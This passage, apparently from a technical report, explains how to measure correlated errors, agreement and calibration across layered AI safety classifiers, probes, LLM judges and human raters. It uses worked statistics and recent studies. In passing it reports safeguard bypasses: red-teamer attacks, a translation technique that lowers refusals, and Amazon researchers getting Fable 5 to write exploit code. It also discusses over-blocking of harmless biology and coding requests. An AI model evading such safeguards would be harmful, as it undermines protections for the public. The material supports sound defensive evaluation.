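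In a cascade, a harmful request gets through if either layer misses it, so correlated errors instead reduce the share that gets through, from 19% with independent errors to 14.5% at a correlation of 0.5. A benign request is blocked only if both layers flag it, so the same correlation raises wrong blocks from 0.01% to about 0.5% of benign requests.

These calculations assume that the layers judge the same input without affecting one another. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, tested a case where this fails. They put seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, a small older model, and sent it 100 benign prompts written as counterparts to harmful ones. The strictest safeguard led to 39 refusals on its own. The total for all seven would have stayed at 39 if their refusals had overlapped fully, and risen to 81 if they had been independent. Tested separately, the seven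 refused 60 different prompts between them, so their false alarms overlapped considerably. But the assembled system refused 83, including 23 that no safeguard had refused alone. Such a system has to be tested as a whole, because two of the safeguards change the prompt or the model's instructions, and this created refusals that neither produced by itself.

### The probe and the classifiers in Constitutional Classifiers++

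Cunningham and colleagues tested whether their activation probe complements an external classifier better than another external classifier does. They used about 7,000 exchanges in which human red-teamers tried to obtain information related to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. None of these red-teamers had contributed to the training data. The team compared a probe on Claude Sonnet 4, a classifier made from Claude Haiku 4.5, and a second classifier about a third as large. They set each threshold to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations.

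The probe and the Haiku classifier agreed less on how to rank exchanges from least to most suspicious than the two external classifiers did, as measured by Spearman rank correlation. A weighted average of the probe's and the Haiku classifier's logits also let fewer attacks succeed than any other combination. Combining the two external classifiers brought only a modest gain, although it needs more computing.

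Cunningham and colleagues interpret the lower rank correlation as a sign of more independent errors. That is plausible, but two classifiers can rank the obvious attacks differently and still miss the same subtle ones. The drop in successful attacks is better evidence because it reflects what got through. They chose the weights on the test data, which somewhat inflates each pair's results, but equal weights did almost as well for the probe and the Haiku classifier. A count of the attacks that both missed, alongside the number each missed, would show how strongly their errors are correlated. They also don't report whether the two classifiers' false alarms coincide.

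### How similar language models' errors are

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared models on multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard of 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. On another leaderboard of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

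The 60% can't be carried over to refusals and flags. With only two possible verdicts, judges that are both wrong always give the same wrong verdict, so what matters is how often they are wrong together. A measure called error consistency captures this. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, build on it. It has the same form as kappa but calculates chance from the judges' accuracies, A₁ and A₂:

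expected = A₁A₂ + (1 − A₁)(1 − A₂)

error consistency = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

Observed agreement is the share of cases on which both layers are right or both are wrong. For the layers that each miss 10% of harmful requests, expected agreement is 0.82. If observed agreement is 0.91, error consistency is 0.5, the same as ρ. Error consistency always equals ρ when the layers have equal error rates.

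Goel and colleagues' measure, CAPA (chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement), uses the models' probabilities instead of their final answers. If one judge puts the chance that a request is harmful at 51% and another at 49%, they give opposite verdicts, but CAPA counts this as about half an agreement. Without probabilities, CAPA for two-way verdicts is the same as error consistency. Across 130 models, similarity rose with accuracy, even between models from different developers. These models are now old, so the size of the effect may have changed.

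*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) provides evidence closer to safety layers. It tested checks on the actions of AI agents, such as deleting a database. Two Claude models acting as judges each missed 10.5% of the 560 actions they should have stopped. If their errors were independent, 1.1% of these actions would have got past both judges, but 5.2% did, which implies a correlation of about 0.43. The correlation of 0.5 in the invented example is therefore realistic. A layer of 174 fixed text-matching rules missed 13.4% of the actions alone, but only 1.3% got past both the rules and one of the judges, close to the 1.4% expected if their errors were independent.

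A layer with low correlation can still perform poorly, however. On an unfamiliar set of cloud and infrastructure actions, the same rules missed 53%. Making a layer more accurate also doesn't always help the system. Yang added rules that cut the rule layer's misses from 13.9% to 11.1% (counting referrals to a human as misses), but the new rules caught nothing that any group of three judges had missed.

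Correlation also limits what a larger panel can add. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine language models judge how pairs of sentences relate logically, for example whether one contradicts the other. With n judges and an average error correlation of r, the number of independent votes they are worth is

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

On the main dataset, the correlation between judges' errors (r) was 0.39, so the nine judges provided about as much information as 2.2 independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges with the same individual accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time when they agreed.

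All these figures depend on the accuracy of the labels. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) reports that a review of 3,107 apparent errors by a guard model found 19.4% to be mistakes in the benchmarks' labels. Such mistakes make accurate layers appear to share errors. If 2% of the "harmful" requests in the worked example were really benign, independent layers would seem to miss 2.9% together instead of 1%, with a correlation of 0.15. Labels from a language model can instead make layers appear to share fewer errors than they do. Kim and colleagues found that a model used as a judge overrates less accurate models, because it marks the wrong answers it shares with them as correct.

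### Is a related classifier an independent check?

Switching to another model family may reduce shared errors only slightly. Gorbett and colleagues used probes to read the verdicts of 15 open models from five families on true and false claims. The average error correlation was 0.36 for pairs within a family and 0.26 for pairs across families, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of probe, that share did not fall. Yang also found no clear gain from using a judge from another company.

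Changing the method looks more promising, given Yang's rules and Anthropic's probe. But using probes doesn't guarantee independent errors. In Gorbett and colleagues' tests, the errors of two models' probes were about as correlated as the errors in their text answers (0.28 and 0.25, respectively). The probes shared fewer errors than the text answers did mainly because they were more accurate. Cunningham and colleagues paired a probe with a classifier, which Gorbett and colleagues didn't test, so the two findings don't conflict.

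Some errors are shared because some cases are hard for everyone. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which independently written programs for the same task failed on the same inputs far more often than expected by chance. If difficulty is the main cause, a model from another company will struggle with the same requests. Estimates of how much difficulty contributes vary widely. Yang attributes 32% to 62% of the excess shared misses to difficulty, depending on the method. Kohli measured difficulty by how much people disagreed, and it explained only 7% to 14% of the panel's shortfall on the main dataset.

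Training a classifier on another classifier's labels links their errors more directly, as with Anthropic's probe and the larger classifier that scored its training data. The trained classifier is more likely to pick up consistent mistakes, such as passing every question about growing weakened viruses, than random ones, which form no pattern to learn. The larger classifier, made from Sonnet 4, was not one of the two in the correlation analysis, so the result can't show how far the probe repeats its mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe performed about as well when trained on the larger classifier's scores as on the original training labels, but two equally accurate probes could differ greatly in how many mistakes they share with the larger classifier.

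A classifier from the same model family as another layer, or trained on that layer's labels, shouldn't count as an independent check unless tests on labelled requests show that it is one. It may still be worth having, because even if the two layers' misses had a correlation of 0.5, it would catch nearly half of what the other layer missed.

### Estimating accuracy without true labels

Latent-class estimation is meant to recover the error rates from verdicts alone. It treats the true label as a hidden variable and usually assumes that the judges' errors are independent given that label. Dawid and Skene published the best-known version in 1979. It starts with a guess at each label, such as the majority verdict, and estimates every judge's error rates as if the guesses were correct. It then uses those rates to recalculate the probability that each request is harmful, giving more weight to judges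 with lower estimated error rates, and repeats both steps until the estimates barely change.

Two judges on one population don't provide enough information for this. There are five unknowns: the prevalence of harmful requests, two miss rates and two false alarm rates. The joint table has four cells, but they must add up to the total, so it supplies only three independent numbers. The invented table of 150 shared objections, 250 by the model alone and 150 by the classifier alone fits both of these explanations, each with independent errors:

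| | No false alarms | No misses |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 800 | about 150 |
| Harmful requests the model answers | 50% | 0% |
| Harmful requests the classifier passes | 62.5% | 0% |
| Benign requests the model refuses | 0% | 0.25% |
| Benign requests the classifier flags | 0% | 0.15% |
| Harmful requests missed by both | 250 | 0 |

One explanation describes a dangerous system and the other an overcautious one. More traffic of the same kind would not separate them.

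Hui and Walter showed in 1980 that adding a second population makes it possible to estimate the judges' error rates, provided that prevalence differs between the populations and the error rates do not. The two tables supply six numbers for six unknowns. Suppose a second source of 100,000 requests raises shared objections from 150 to 1,500. If the layers raise no false alarms, their lone objections should also rise tenfold, from 400 to 4,000. If the layers never miss, all lone objections are false alarms, and their number should stay just under 400. Equal error rates are hard to justify for safety layers because biology researchers and general users send different kinds of borderline requests.

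Adding a third judge gives seven observed numbers for seven unknowns, which is enough to estimate each judge's accuracy if their errors are independent and they do better than chance. Shared errors can make the estimate badly wrong without any sign in the data. Suppose three judges raise no false alarms and each miss 10% of harmful requests. Half of each judge's misses are requests that all three miss, and the rest are independent. The requests that all three miss look exactly like benign traffic, so the method counts them as benign. It fits the data perfectly but reports a miss rate of 5.3% instead of 10%.

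Gorbett and colleagues saw this kind of failure in practice. They used Dawid and Skene's method to estimate a ceiling on the errors two models share. On a set of film reviews, the true figure exceeded that ceiling for 51 of 78 model pairs, judged by their text answers. Medical statisticians have long known the problem. *MetaBayesDTA* (2022) notes that independence is usually unreasonable to assume in clinical practice, and its accuracy estimates for a dementia questionnaire fell when the statistical model allowed dependent errors. But allowing dependence adds unknowns. *The cost of not having a perfect reference in diagnostic accuracy studies* (2016) cites work by Albert and Dodd in which statistical models with different kinds of dependence fitted the data equally well but gave different accuracies.

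Checking for contradictions is more limited, but it doesn't require labels or assuming independence. Gorbett and colleagues asked models separately about a claim and its opposite, such as "sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two". If two models accept both, they share at least one error. The rate of such cases is a lower bound on the rate of shared errors, because it misses cases where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one. After correction for a tendency to say yes, the check found 30% to 78% of the shared errors in the models' text answers, depending on the dataset. A developer could apply it to two LLM graders by asking each whether the policy covers a request and, separately, whether it leaves the request out. The check doesn't work for a classifier that only returns a score, because the classifier can't answer the second question.

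To measure the full error correlation, the developer needs requests with trustworthy labels. If 100,000 ordinary requests include 100 harmful ones, even the correlated layers would share only five or six misses, so it is more practical to build a set of harmful requests for the purpose. In a set of 1,000, 10 shared misses would give a 95% interval of about 0.5% to 1.8% for the shared-miss rate, and 55 would give 4.2% to 7.1%. In a set of 100, one shared miss would give an interval from almost zero to 5.4%, which is too wide to tell independent layers from strongly correlated ones.

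## Disagreement caused by thresholds and poor calibration

Labelled requests can also help explain why two layers disagree when both apply the same policy. One layer may rank requests the same way as the other but start flagging at a lower score. A layer may be poorly calibrated, so its probabilities are wrong. Or a layer may rank requests badly, scoring harmless ones above harmful ones. A developer can move a threshold in minutes and correct probabilities with a formula, but usually has to retrain the classifier to fix bad ranking.

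Here are invented scores from three classifiers for six biology requests. Each classifier flags above 50%.

| Request | Policy covers it? | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explain a blood test result | No | 2% | 10% | 55% |
| Explain how vaccines work | No | 10% | 35% | 5% |
| Summarise the history of ricin | No | 30% | 65% | 70% |
| Say why a weakened virus grows poorly | Yes | 60% | 85% | 30% |
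| Improve the yield of a virus culture | Yes | 80% | 95% | 60% |
| Make a virus spread more easily | Yes | 97% | 99% | 90% |

Suppose A's probabilities are accurate. B ranks the requests in the same order, but its scores are too high, so it also flags the history of ricin. A would flag the same four requests if its threshold were 25%, so you can't tell a low threshold from inflated probabilities by the verdicts alone. C flags two harmless requests and misses the weakened virus. Changing the threshold can't fix C, because any threshold low enough to flag the weakened virus also flags the blood test and the ricin question.

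### Sweeping the threshold

In a threshold sweep, the analyst recalculates a classifier's verdicts at many thresholds and records the true positive rate (hit rate) and false positive rate (false alarm rate) at each. Plotting the first against the second gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area under this curve is the chance that a random covered request scores higher than a random uncovered one. It is 1 for A and B, but 0.67 for C, because C puts only six of the nine possible pairs in the right order.

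A sweep can also test agreement, which needs no labels. The analyst raises the threshold of the layer that flags more until both layers flag equally often, then recalculates kappa. At a threshold of 75%, B flags exactly what A flags. C flags three requests at a threshold of about 57%, but it still disagrees with A about the ricin question and the weakened virus.

The method requires scores, but a refusal has no score attached. The share of repeated runs in which the model refuses can serve as a rough score. An LLM grader can give a rating from 1 to 5 instead of a yes or no.

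### Two judges with the same rubric

An October 2026 study shows how much can be learned when the judges give only verdicts. Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal*, translated parts of harmful requests into Chinese or Spanish to see whether models would refuse less often. Two models from different companies, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Qwen3.8 Flash, judged the responses. Both used the same rubric, which defines unsafe compliance as giving operationally useful content that advances the harmful behaviour. Their verdicts on 2,376 pilot responses from Gemini 2.5 Flash were:

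| | Qwen: unsafe | Qwen: not unsafe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude: unsafe | 147 | 5 | 152 |
| Claude: not unsafe | 266 | 1,958 | 2,224 |
| Total | 413 | 1,963 | 2,376 |

Raw agreement is 88.6%, and unrelated judges with the same totals would reach 78.4%:

κ = (0.886 − 0.784) / (1 − 0.784) = 0.47

With these totals, kappa could be at most 0.49, which the judges would have reached if Qwen had also marked all 152 of the responses Claude marked unsafe, instead of 147 of them. The low kappa therefore comes almost entirely from the difference in how often the two judges mark responses unsafe.

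Qwen called unsafe all but five of the responses that Claude called unsafe. A difference in thresholds would produce this pattern, because if two judges rank responses alike, every response above the higher threshold is also above the lower one. If they ranked responses differently, each would call a good number of responses unsafe that the other did not. If their verdicts were unrelated, both judges would have called about 26 responses unsafe.

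Nesting still does not prove that thresholds caused the disagreement, because the published table does not show how Qwen would rank the responses it marked. If Qwen had given scores, the analyst could have raised its threshold until it also marked 152 responses. Kappa would rise to 0.96 if the 147 shared responses had Qwen's highest scores. If they were scattered at random among the 413 that Qwen marked, only about 54 would remain shared and kappa would fall to 0.31.

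Results from a third judge make the threshold explanation more likely. GPT-4o labelled 354 of the Gemini responses and disagreed with Claude about unsafe compliance on 53 of them. Qwen agreed with GPT-4o on 42 of those 53, although it disagreed with Claude on only 11% of the pilot responses overall. Qwen's additional verdicts are therefore not random. Zhou and colleagues say the pattern is consistent with different thresholds for operational detail but doesn't establish the cause.

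The same two judges agreed on refusals in 97.9% of cases, with a kappa of 0.955. Their disagreements went 25 one way and 24 the other, so neither judge was stricter overall. As in Al Hasan and Biswas's comparison, the judges diverged on harm but not on refusals. Responses to harmful requests range from useless to dangerous, and many can fall between two judges' thresholds.

The number of responses that fall between the two judges' thresholds depends on the responses being judged. In the main experiment, Claude marked 184 Gemini responses as unsafe, and Qwen marked 183 of those plus 45 others. Qwen's unsafe verdicts included nearly all of Claude's, as they had in the pilot, but kappa was higher, at 0.88. Claude's unsafe rate had hardly changed since the pilot, from 6.4% to 6.9%, while Qwen's had halved from 17.4% to 8.5%. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the rarity of unsafe responses may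 have lowered kappa in the pilot for another model, DeepSeek, but Claude's steady rate makes that a poor explanation for Gemini. The pilot also used different prompts, and its judges read at most 4,000 characters of each response. Either difference could have affected kappa.

The verdicts were no longer nested for GPT-5.4 mini, which almost never complied. Claude marked five of its responses unsafe and Qwen marked 19, with only one response in common, giving a kappa of 0.08. Five unsafe verdicts are too few to show whether the judges ranked those responses differently.

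None of this shows which threshold is right, so Zhou and colleagues had two people label 185 responses from the main experiment, and decided the few unresolved cases themselves. In the final labels, 15 responses were unsafe. Each judge flagged 14 of these, but Claude also flagged six others and Qwen seven. By this standard, even Claude, which gave fewer unsafe verdicts, flagged too readily. The sample doesn't include the pilot responses, so it can't show whether the 266 that only Qwen flagged were unsafe.

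A difference in threshold between judges is a much bigger problem for a developer who publishes an unsafe rate than for one who uses a single judge to compare two versions of a model. In the pilot, replacing Claude with Qwen as the judge nearly tripled the unsafe rate, but the estimated effect of translating the harmful part of a request fell only from 11.5 to 9.9 percentage points.

### Measuring calibration

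To check a classifier's probabilities, an analyst groups requests by score and compares the average stated probability in each group with the share of requests that the policy covers. Here is an invented classifier on 10,000 requests:

| Average stated probability | Requests | Share the policy covers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9,000 | 1% | 4 points |
| 50% | 600 | 20% | 30 points |
| 90% | 400 | 50% | 40 points |

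A reliability diagram plots the covered share against the stated probability. A well-calibrated classifier follows the diagonal, and this one falls below it everywhere because it overstates the probability that a request is covered. Expected calibration error (ECE) averages the gaps, weighted by the number of requests in each group:

ECE = 0.90 × 0.04 + 0.06 × 0.30 + 0.04 × 0.40 = 0.07

More than half of this total comes from the 9,000 requests that the classifier would never flag. Like raw agreement, ECE mostly describes easy traffic when harmful requests are rare. If 0.1% of requests are harmful, a classifier that reports 0.1% for every request has an ECE of zero but can't tell harmful requests from harmless ones. ECE also depends on where the analyst draws the group boundaries, since opposite errors within a group cancel out. For a safety classifier, the gap in the groups around the threshold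 is more informative than the average gap.

A classifier can also lose its calibration when it moves from training data to live traffic. Suppose half of its training examples were harmful and it learned accurate probabilities for that mix. On traffic where one request in a thousand is harmful, a score of 90% corresponds to a true probability of about 0.9%, because the odds of 9 to 1 must be divided by 999. This assumes that harmful requests look the same as they did in training, and so do harmless ones. The change doesn't affect how the classifier ranks requests, and subtracting 6.9 from every logit corrects the probabilities.

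Temperature scaling corrects a different error, scores that are too extreme, by dividing every logit by a constant that the developer fits on labelled data. This changes no verdict when the threshold is 50%. A single classifier also doesn't need accurate probabilities if the developer chooses its threshold by the share of ordinary traffic it flags, as Cunningham and colleagues did with WildChat.

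Calibration matters more when a system combines scores, because an overconfident layer can outweigh one that is closer to the truth. In the earlier example of the Sonnet 4.5 formula, the probe's logit was 1, the classifier's was −3, and the weighted result of −0.80 let the exchange pass. If the classifier was overconfident and its logit should have been −1, the corrected result would be 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.10, a probability of 52%, and the system would flag the exchange.

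### Guard models and the "controversial" label

In *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested nine guard models on 12 benchmarks and found that the models tended to be overconfident. Calibration was much worse on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around safeguards. Temperature scaling improved calibration, as did contextual calibration, which estimates a model's bias from an input without content, so it needs no labelled data.

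Those models are now old, and newer comparisons can leave calibration out. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* tests more recent guard models on 7,232 prompts. The firm worked with NVIDIA, which makes several of the models. The benchmark reports the share of unsafe prompts that each model catches and the share of safe prompts that it allows. Some models do better on the first measure and others on the second. The benchmark reduces each model's output to "safe" or "unsafe", so its results describe one operating point per model and don't show how the model would perform at another threshold or whether its probabilities are accurate.

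The guard models tested include Qwen3Guard, a family from Alibaba's Qwen team. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes three labels, "safe", "unsafe" and "controversial". Content is controversial if its harmfulness depends on the context or the application's rules. It counts as unsafe under a strict setting and safe under a loose one. To find training examples for the controversial label, the team looked for items on which stricter and looser versions of the classifier disagreed.

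Qwen3Guard's middle label, controversial, lets an analyst compare two thresholds without any scores. Suppose the model refuses 40 of 1,000 requests, and Qwen3Guard labels 30 requests unsafe and 50 controversial. If the refusals include all 30 unsafe requests and ten controversial ones, positive agreement is 0.86 under the loose setting, which counts controversial requests as safe, and 0.67 under the strict setting, which counts them as unsafe. Every disagreement concerns a controversial request, so the model's refusal boundary lies within that category. If the model had answered ten of the unsafe requests, those disagreements would remain under either setting. Researchers who report Qwen3Guard verdicts as simply safe or unsafe should state how they counted controversial requests.

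### Discriminability and bias

Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people detect faint signals, describes a judge with two numbers. Discriminability, d′, measures how well the judge separates harmful requests from harmless ones. The criterion, c, measures bias, meaning how readily the judge objects in general. With H as the hit rate and FA as the false alarm rate, the formulas are:

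d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(FA)]

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 97.7% becomes 2. A lower c means more objections. A guard model that catches 95% of unsafe prompts and allows 80% of safe ones has a d′ of 2.49, as does one that catches 80% and allows 95%. Their values of c are −0.40 and 0.40, so they differ only in bias.

Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) used these formulas in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* to find out what a system prompt changes. They gave 13 models the same requests under eight kinds of system prompt, with instructions such as to answer directly, refuse harmful requests or ask when the user's intent was unclear. Each kind had three levels of clarity: a vague prompt that only named the priority, an explicit one that gave conditions, and a still more explicit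 one that also included instructions for doubtful cases.

The table shows partial eta squared, the share of variation that a factor explains once the other factors have explained theirs.

| Factor | Effect on discriminability | Effect on criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Which model | 0.914 | 0.942 |
| Kind of system prompt | 0.080 | 0.286 |
| Clarity of the prompt | 0.014 | 0.188 |

All 13 models refused more readily when the prompt emphasised refusing than when it emphasised answering. The average criterion was 0.553 with prompts that emphasised answering and 0.302 with those that emphasised refusing. For a model with a d′ of 2.4, close to the study's averages, that difference would raise refusals of unsafe requests from 74% to 82% and of safe ones from 4% to 7%. Clearer prompts also made models refuse more, but had no significant effect on d′.

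The two numbers are less separate than they appear, because the analysis counts every response other than a refusal as compliance. A clarifying question about a dangerous request therefore counts as a miss, which may be why prompts that encouraged questions had a lower d′ (2.28) than those that encouraged answers (2.46). The labels are also uncertain. A small model, Llama 3.1 8B, assigned them from the response alone, and a human rater agreed with the final labels on only 72 of 105 responses. Most of the disagreements concerned safe partial help. To save money, Gupta and Tanwisuth sent only 28 to 30 requests to each of the three proprietary models (GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro), so they caution against comparing d′ directly across models.

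Anthropic's figures for its own models fit the main result. The September system card gives rates with and without the claude.ai system prompt. Counting every harmless response to a harmful request as a hit gives these values:

| Model | d′, API | d′, claude.ai | c, API | c, claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 4.91 | 4.78 | 0.67 | 0.21 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 4.35 | 4.57 | 0.34 | −0.13 |

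The system prompt lowered the criterion by almost half a point for both models, while d′ fell slightly for one and rose slightly for the other. (The values are much higher than in the 13-model study because the test requests differ.) Adding a cautious system prompt should therefore make a model match a strict classifier more often, without making it much better at recognising harmful requests.

### Claude Fable 5's classifiers from June to September 2026

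Anthropic launched Fable 5 on June 9, 2026 with classifiers it had deliberately tuned to be cautious. Most requests about biology and chemistry fell back to Claude Opus 4.8. In Anthropic's early data, fewer than 5% of sessions involved a fallback. The Hacker News (2026) pointed out that this figure includes justified blocks, so it is an upper limit on disruption and not a false positive rate. It is also an average over all users, so a biologist could trigger a fallback in every session without changing the figure much.

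Independent tests that month showed that the effect was uneven. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, Artificial Analysis recorded fallbacks on about 8% of the tasks in its general index, most of them science questions. The safeguards stopped about 35% of tasks on Agents' Last Exam and nearly 100% of the biology and cybersecurity questions in tests by Vals AI. Yet counting every stopped question as a failure lowered Fable's overall score on the Vals index only from 75.14% to 74.92%. The benchmarks contain a much higher share of technical questions than ordinary traffic does, so these rates don't contradict the 5% figure.

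On June 12, the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed its safeguards, and Anthropic suspended access. With the safeguards bypassed, Fable had identified software vulnerabilities and, in one case, written code that demonstrated an exploit. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that less capable models could do the same. Fable returned on July 1 with a new cybersecurity classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

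In August, Anthropic rewrote its biology classifier's rules to exempt harmless uses in detail, asked internal and outside experts for comments, produced new training data and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, biology fallbacks, in which a request is sent to another model, fell by about 85%. The change mainly helped users asking about symptoms, lab results and coursework. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the fallback model, which by then was Opus 5.

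An 85% drop could come from narrower rules, a higher threshold or better ranking. Anthropic mentions both new rules and a classifier that is better at telling harmless requests from dual-use ones. It also says the new version still "generally" triggers on harmful and dual-use research, but gives no hit rates from before and after the change. Without those rates, nobody outside Anthropic can calculate how much of the drop comes from better ranking and how much from narrower rules or a higher threshold.

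Fable 5.1 kept the biology safeguards in September and came with a wide safety margin for cybersecurity, which Anthropic justified by the model's greater abilities. The system card calls the margin "wider" without saying what it is compared with. The comparison seems most likely to be with Opus 5, because its classifiers block less than Fable 5.1's. Part of the improvement over Fable 5 comes from a rule change that lets Fable 5.1 look for vulnerabilities in source code, though not in compiled programs. Claude Sonnet 5's more permissive classifiers blocked less defensive coding than Fable 5.1's, but they missed some of the prohibited searches for vulnerabilities in compiled programs.

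### Mistakes and deliberate blocks

Because of the safety margin, much of what Fable's users experienced as error was intentional. A post that Anthropic published after the relaunch sorts cybersecurity requests by the result it intended for Fable 5:

| Category | Example | Intended result |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Writing ransomware | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, developing exploits | Block |
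| Low-risk dual use | Finding vulnerabilities that other tools already find | Allow many, block a large fraction as a margin |
| Benign | Debugging, patching known vulnerabilities | Allow |

Like the vaccine researcher, an authorised penetration tester can be innocent and still be correctly blocked. Blocking a search for well-known vulnerabilities is an accepted effect of the safety margin, while blocking a debugging question is an unintended false positive. The post itself doesn't clearly separate these last two cases, because it also attributes blocks on benign work to the safety margin.

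A margin can be rational even if nearly everything in it is harmless. Let p be the probability that a request is harmful. Flagging it costs less on average than allowing it when p times the cost of a miss exceeds (1 − p) times the cost of a false alarm. The best threshold is therefore

threshold = cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

If missing a harmful request is 99 times as bad as flagging a harmless one, the developer should flag every request with more than a 1% chance of being harmful. Among requests that a well-calibrated classifier scores at 5%, 95% are harmless, and the developer blocks them knowingly. If only one in 10,000 requests at that score is actually harmful, poor calibration has made the safety margin wider than the developer intended. If harmless debugging questions score 95%, the classifier is wrong about them.

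For a joint table, it helps to store each flag's score and separate the flags that would remain without the margin from those that exist only because of it. Suppose a classifier's threshold is 1%, but the developer would use 50% without a margin. The classifier flags 300 requests that the model answers, and 240 of them score between 1% and 50%. Those 240 are weak evidence that the model is too lenient, because the classifier rates them as probably harmless. The other 60 deserve review first.

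A category can have a low false positive rate and still trigger many fallbacks, because blocks on dual-use content add to the fallback rate but don't count as false positives. On its help page, Anthropic lists biology among the categories with the lowest false positive rates as of September 2026, but also advises professional biologists not to use Fable for their research because so much of it triggers a fallback.

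## Disagreement among human annotators

Zhou and colleagues checked their two judges against human labels, which works only if most informed people would give the same labels. People usually agree on whether a response is a refusal, as Quan and colleagues' annotators did. They agree much less on whether a response is safe, so a developer has to decide whose safety judgments the layers should match.

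### The DICES conversations

Most safety datasets keep one label per item, often the majority verdict of three to five raters. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) instead includes every rater's verdict. One set has 350 conversations of up to five turns in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe answer. The same 123 raters in the United States, recruited for a balance of ages and ethnic groups, rated the chatbot's last reply in every conversation. They answered 16 questions about harmful content, bias, misinformation, politics and policy violations, and a single "yes" made that rater's verdict "unsafe". A companion set has 990 conversations with 60 to 70 ratings each, from raters in India and the United States.

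Aroyo and colleagues removed 19 of the 123 raters for low-quality work, such as rating suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. The other 104 judged conversations safe just over 60% of the time and unsafe 33% of the time, and were unsure 6% of the time. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) gives an alpha of 0.24 for the full panel. If that figure treats all differences between labels alike, two randomly chosen raters gave different verdicts on about 40% of the conversations.

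In-house trust and safety experts, who write guidelines for raters, also labelled the 350 conversations. Their labels differed from the panel's majority label on 34% of the conversations. The experts said unsafe and the majority said safe on 30%, while the reverse happened on only 4%. A classifier that reproduced the experts' labels perfectly would therefore score 66% against the majority. Because most of the disagreements were in the same direction, the experts probably had a lower threshold than the public for calling a conversation unsafe, or knew of rules that the public didn't.

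It is less clear why the raters disagreed. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) cites DICES as evidence that demographic factors systematically predict safety ratings. But in *Modeling Annotator Disagreement*, demographics predicted individual ratings only weakly in DICES, though they did so strongly, especially age, in a dataset of toxic comments with a similar alpha (0.27). Both findings can be true, because small differences between group averages are easy to detect with 36,400 ratings, even if a rater's age and ethnicity are of little use in predicting that person's ratings.

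### Text and image safety since 2025

*PluriHarms* (2026) targets borderline cases with 150 prompts, each rated by the same 100 people on a scale from benign to harmful. Raters judged prompts about imminent risks and tangible harms to be more harmful. Their education and past experience of toxic content, together with the prompt's topic, explained part of the disagreement. Tailoring predictions to each rater significantly improved their accuracy.

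Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) report the largest recent study of images in *Whose View of Safety?* They selected 1,000 pairs of a prompt and a generated image, giving priority to pairs on which earlier raters had split. They recruited raters from 30 groups, defined by combinations of gender, age and ethnicity, and kept the 637 who passed attention checks. Raters from 20 to 30 of the groups scored each pair on a five-point scale, once for harm to themselves and once for harm to others. Overall reliability was 0.24, the same as the alpha for DICES, though favoring split pairs must have lowered the figure for the image study.

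The group differences were real but small. The probability that a woman gave a higher harm-to-self score than a man was 0.55, where 0.5 would mean no difference. For Black and White raters, the figure was 0.57. For harm to others, the two probabilities were 0.52 and 0.53. *Just a strange pic* (2025), which used images from the same source, also found higher average scores among women.

Small average differences between groups of raters can still change the verdict on particular images. Rastogi and colleagues simulated panels of five raters drawn from one group and compared them with panels drawn from everyone else. Panels of South Asian, Latinx or Black raters flagged 24 to 28 images that the other panels passed, out of 450 in the bias category.

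The study also compared three conventional safety judges: the majority vote of raters trained on a written policy, and two image classifiers, LlavaGuard and ShieldGemma. Their agreement varied a lot by type of harm:

| Type of harm | Pairs | All three: safe | All three: unsafe | Split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | 450 | 68% | 4% | 28% |
| Sexually explicit | 300 | 38% | 17% | 45% |
| Violent | 250 | 35% | 8% | 57% |

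The three judges were unanimous most often on bias, the category where all three also missed many of the images that the diverse panel found harmful. Someone who looked only at agreement between the judges would have concluded that they handled bias best. Whether these misses are errors depends on the standard. The written policy may not have covered what offended the panel, and Rastogi and colleagues used the higher of each rater's two scores, which makes the panel look stricter.

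### Carelessness, instructions, context and values

Suppose ten biologists judge the vaccine researcher's question and four flag it. One of the four may have clicked through without reading. Another may have thought the rules cover any work with a live virus, because nobody told her about vaccine strains. The third can't tell who is asking and assumes the worst. The fourth understands the rules and the request but thinks no chatbot should help anyone grow a virus. The six-to-four vote doesn't distinguish these reasons, but the developer would have to respond to each differently, by dropping the careless rater, rewriting the rule, supplying the missing context, or deciding whether to overrule a considered objection.

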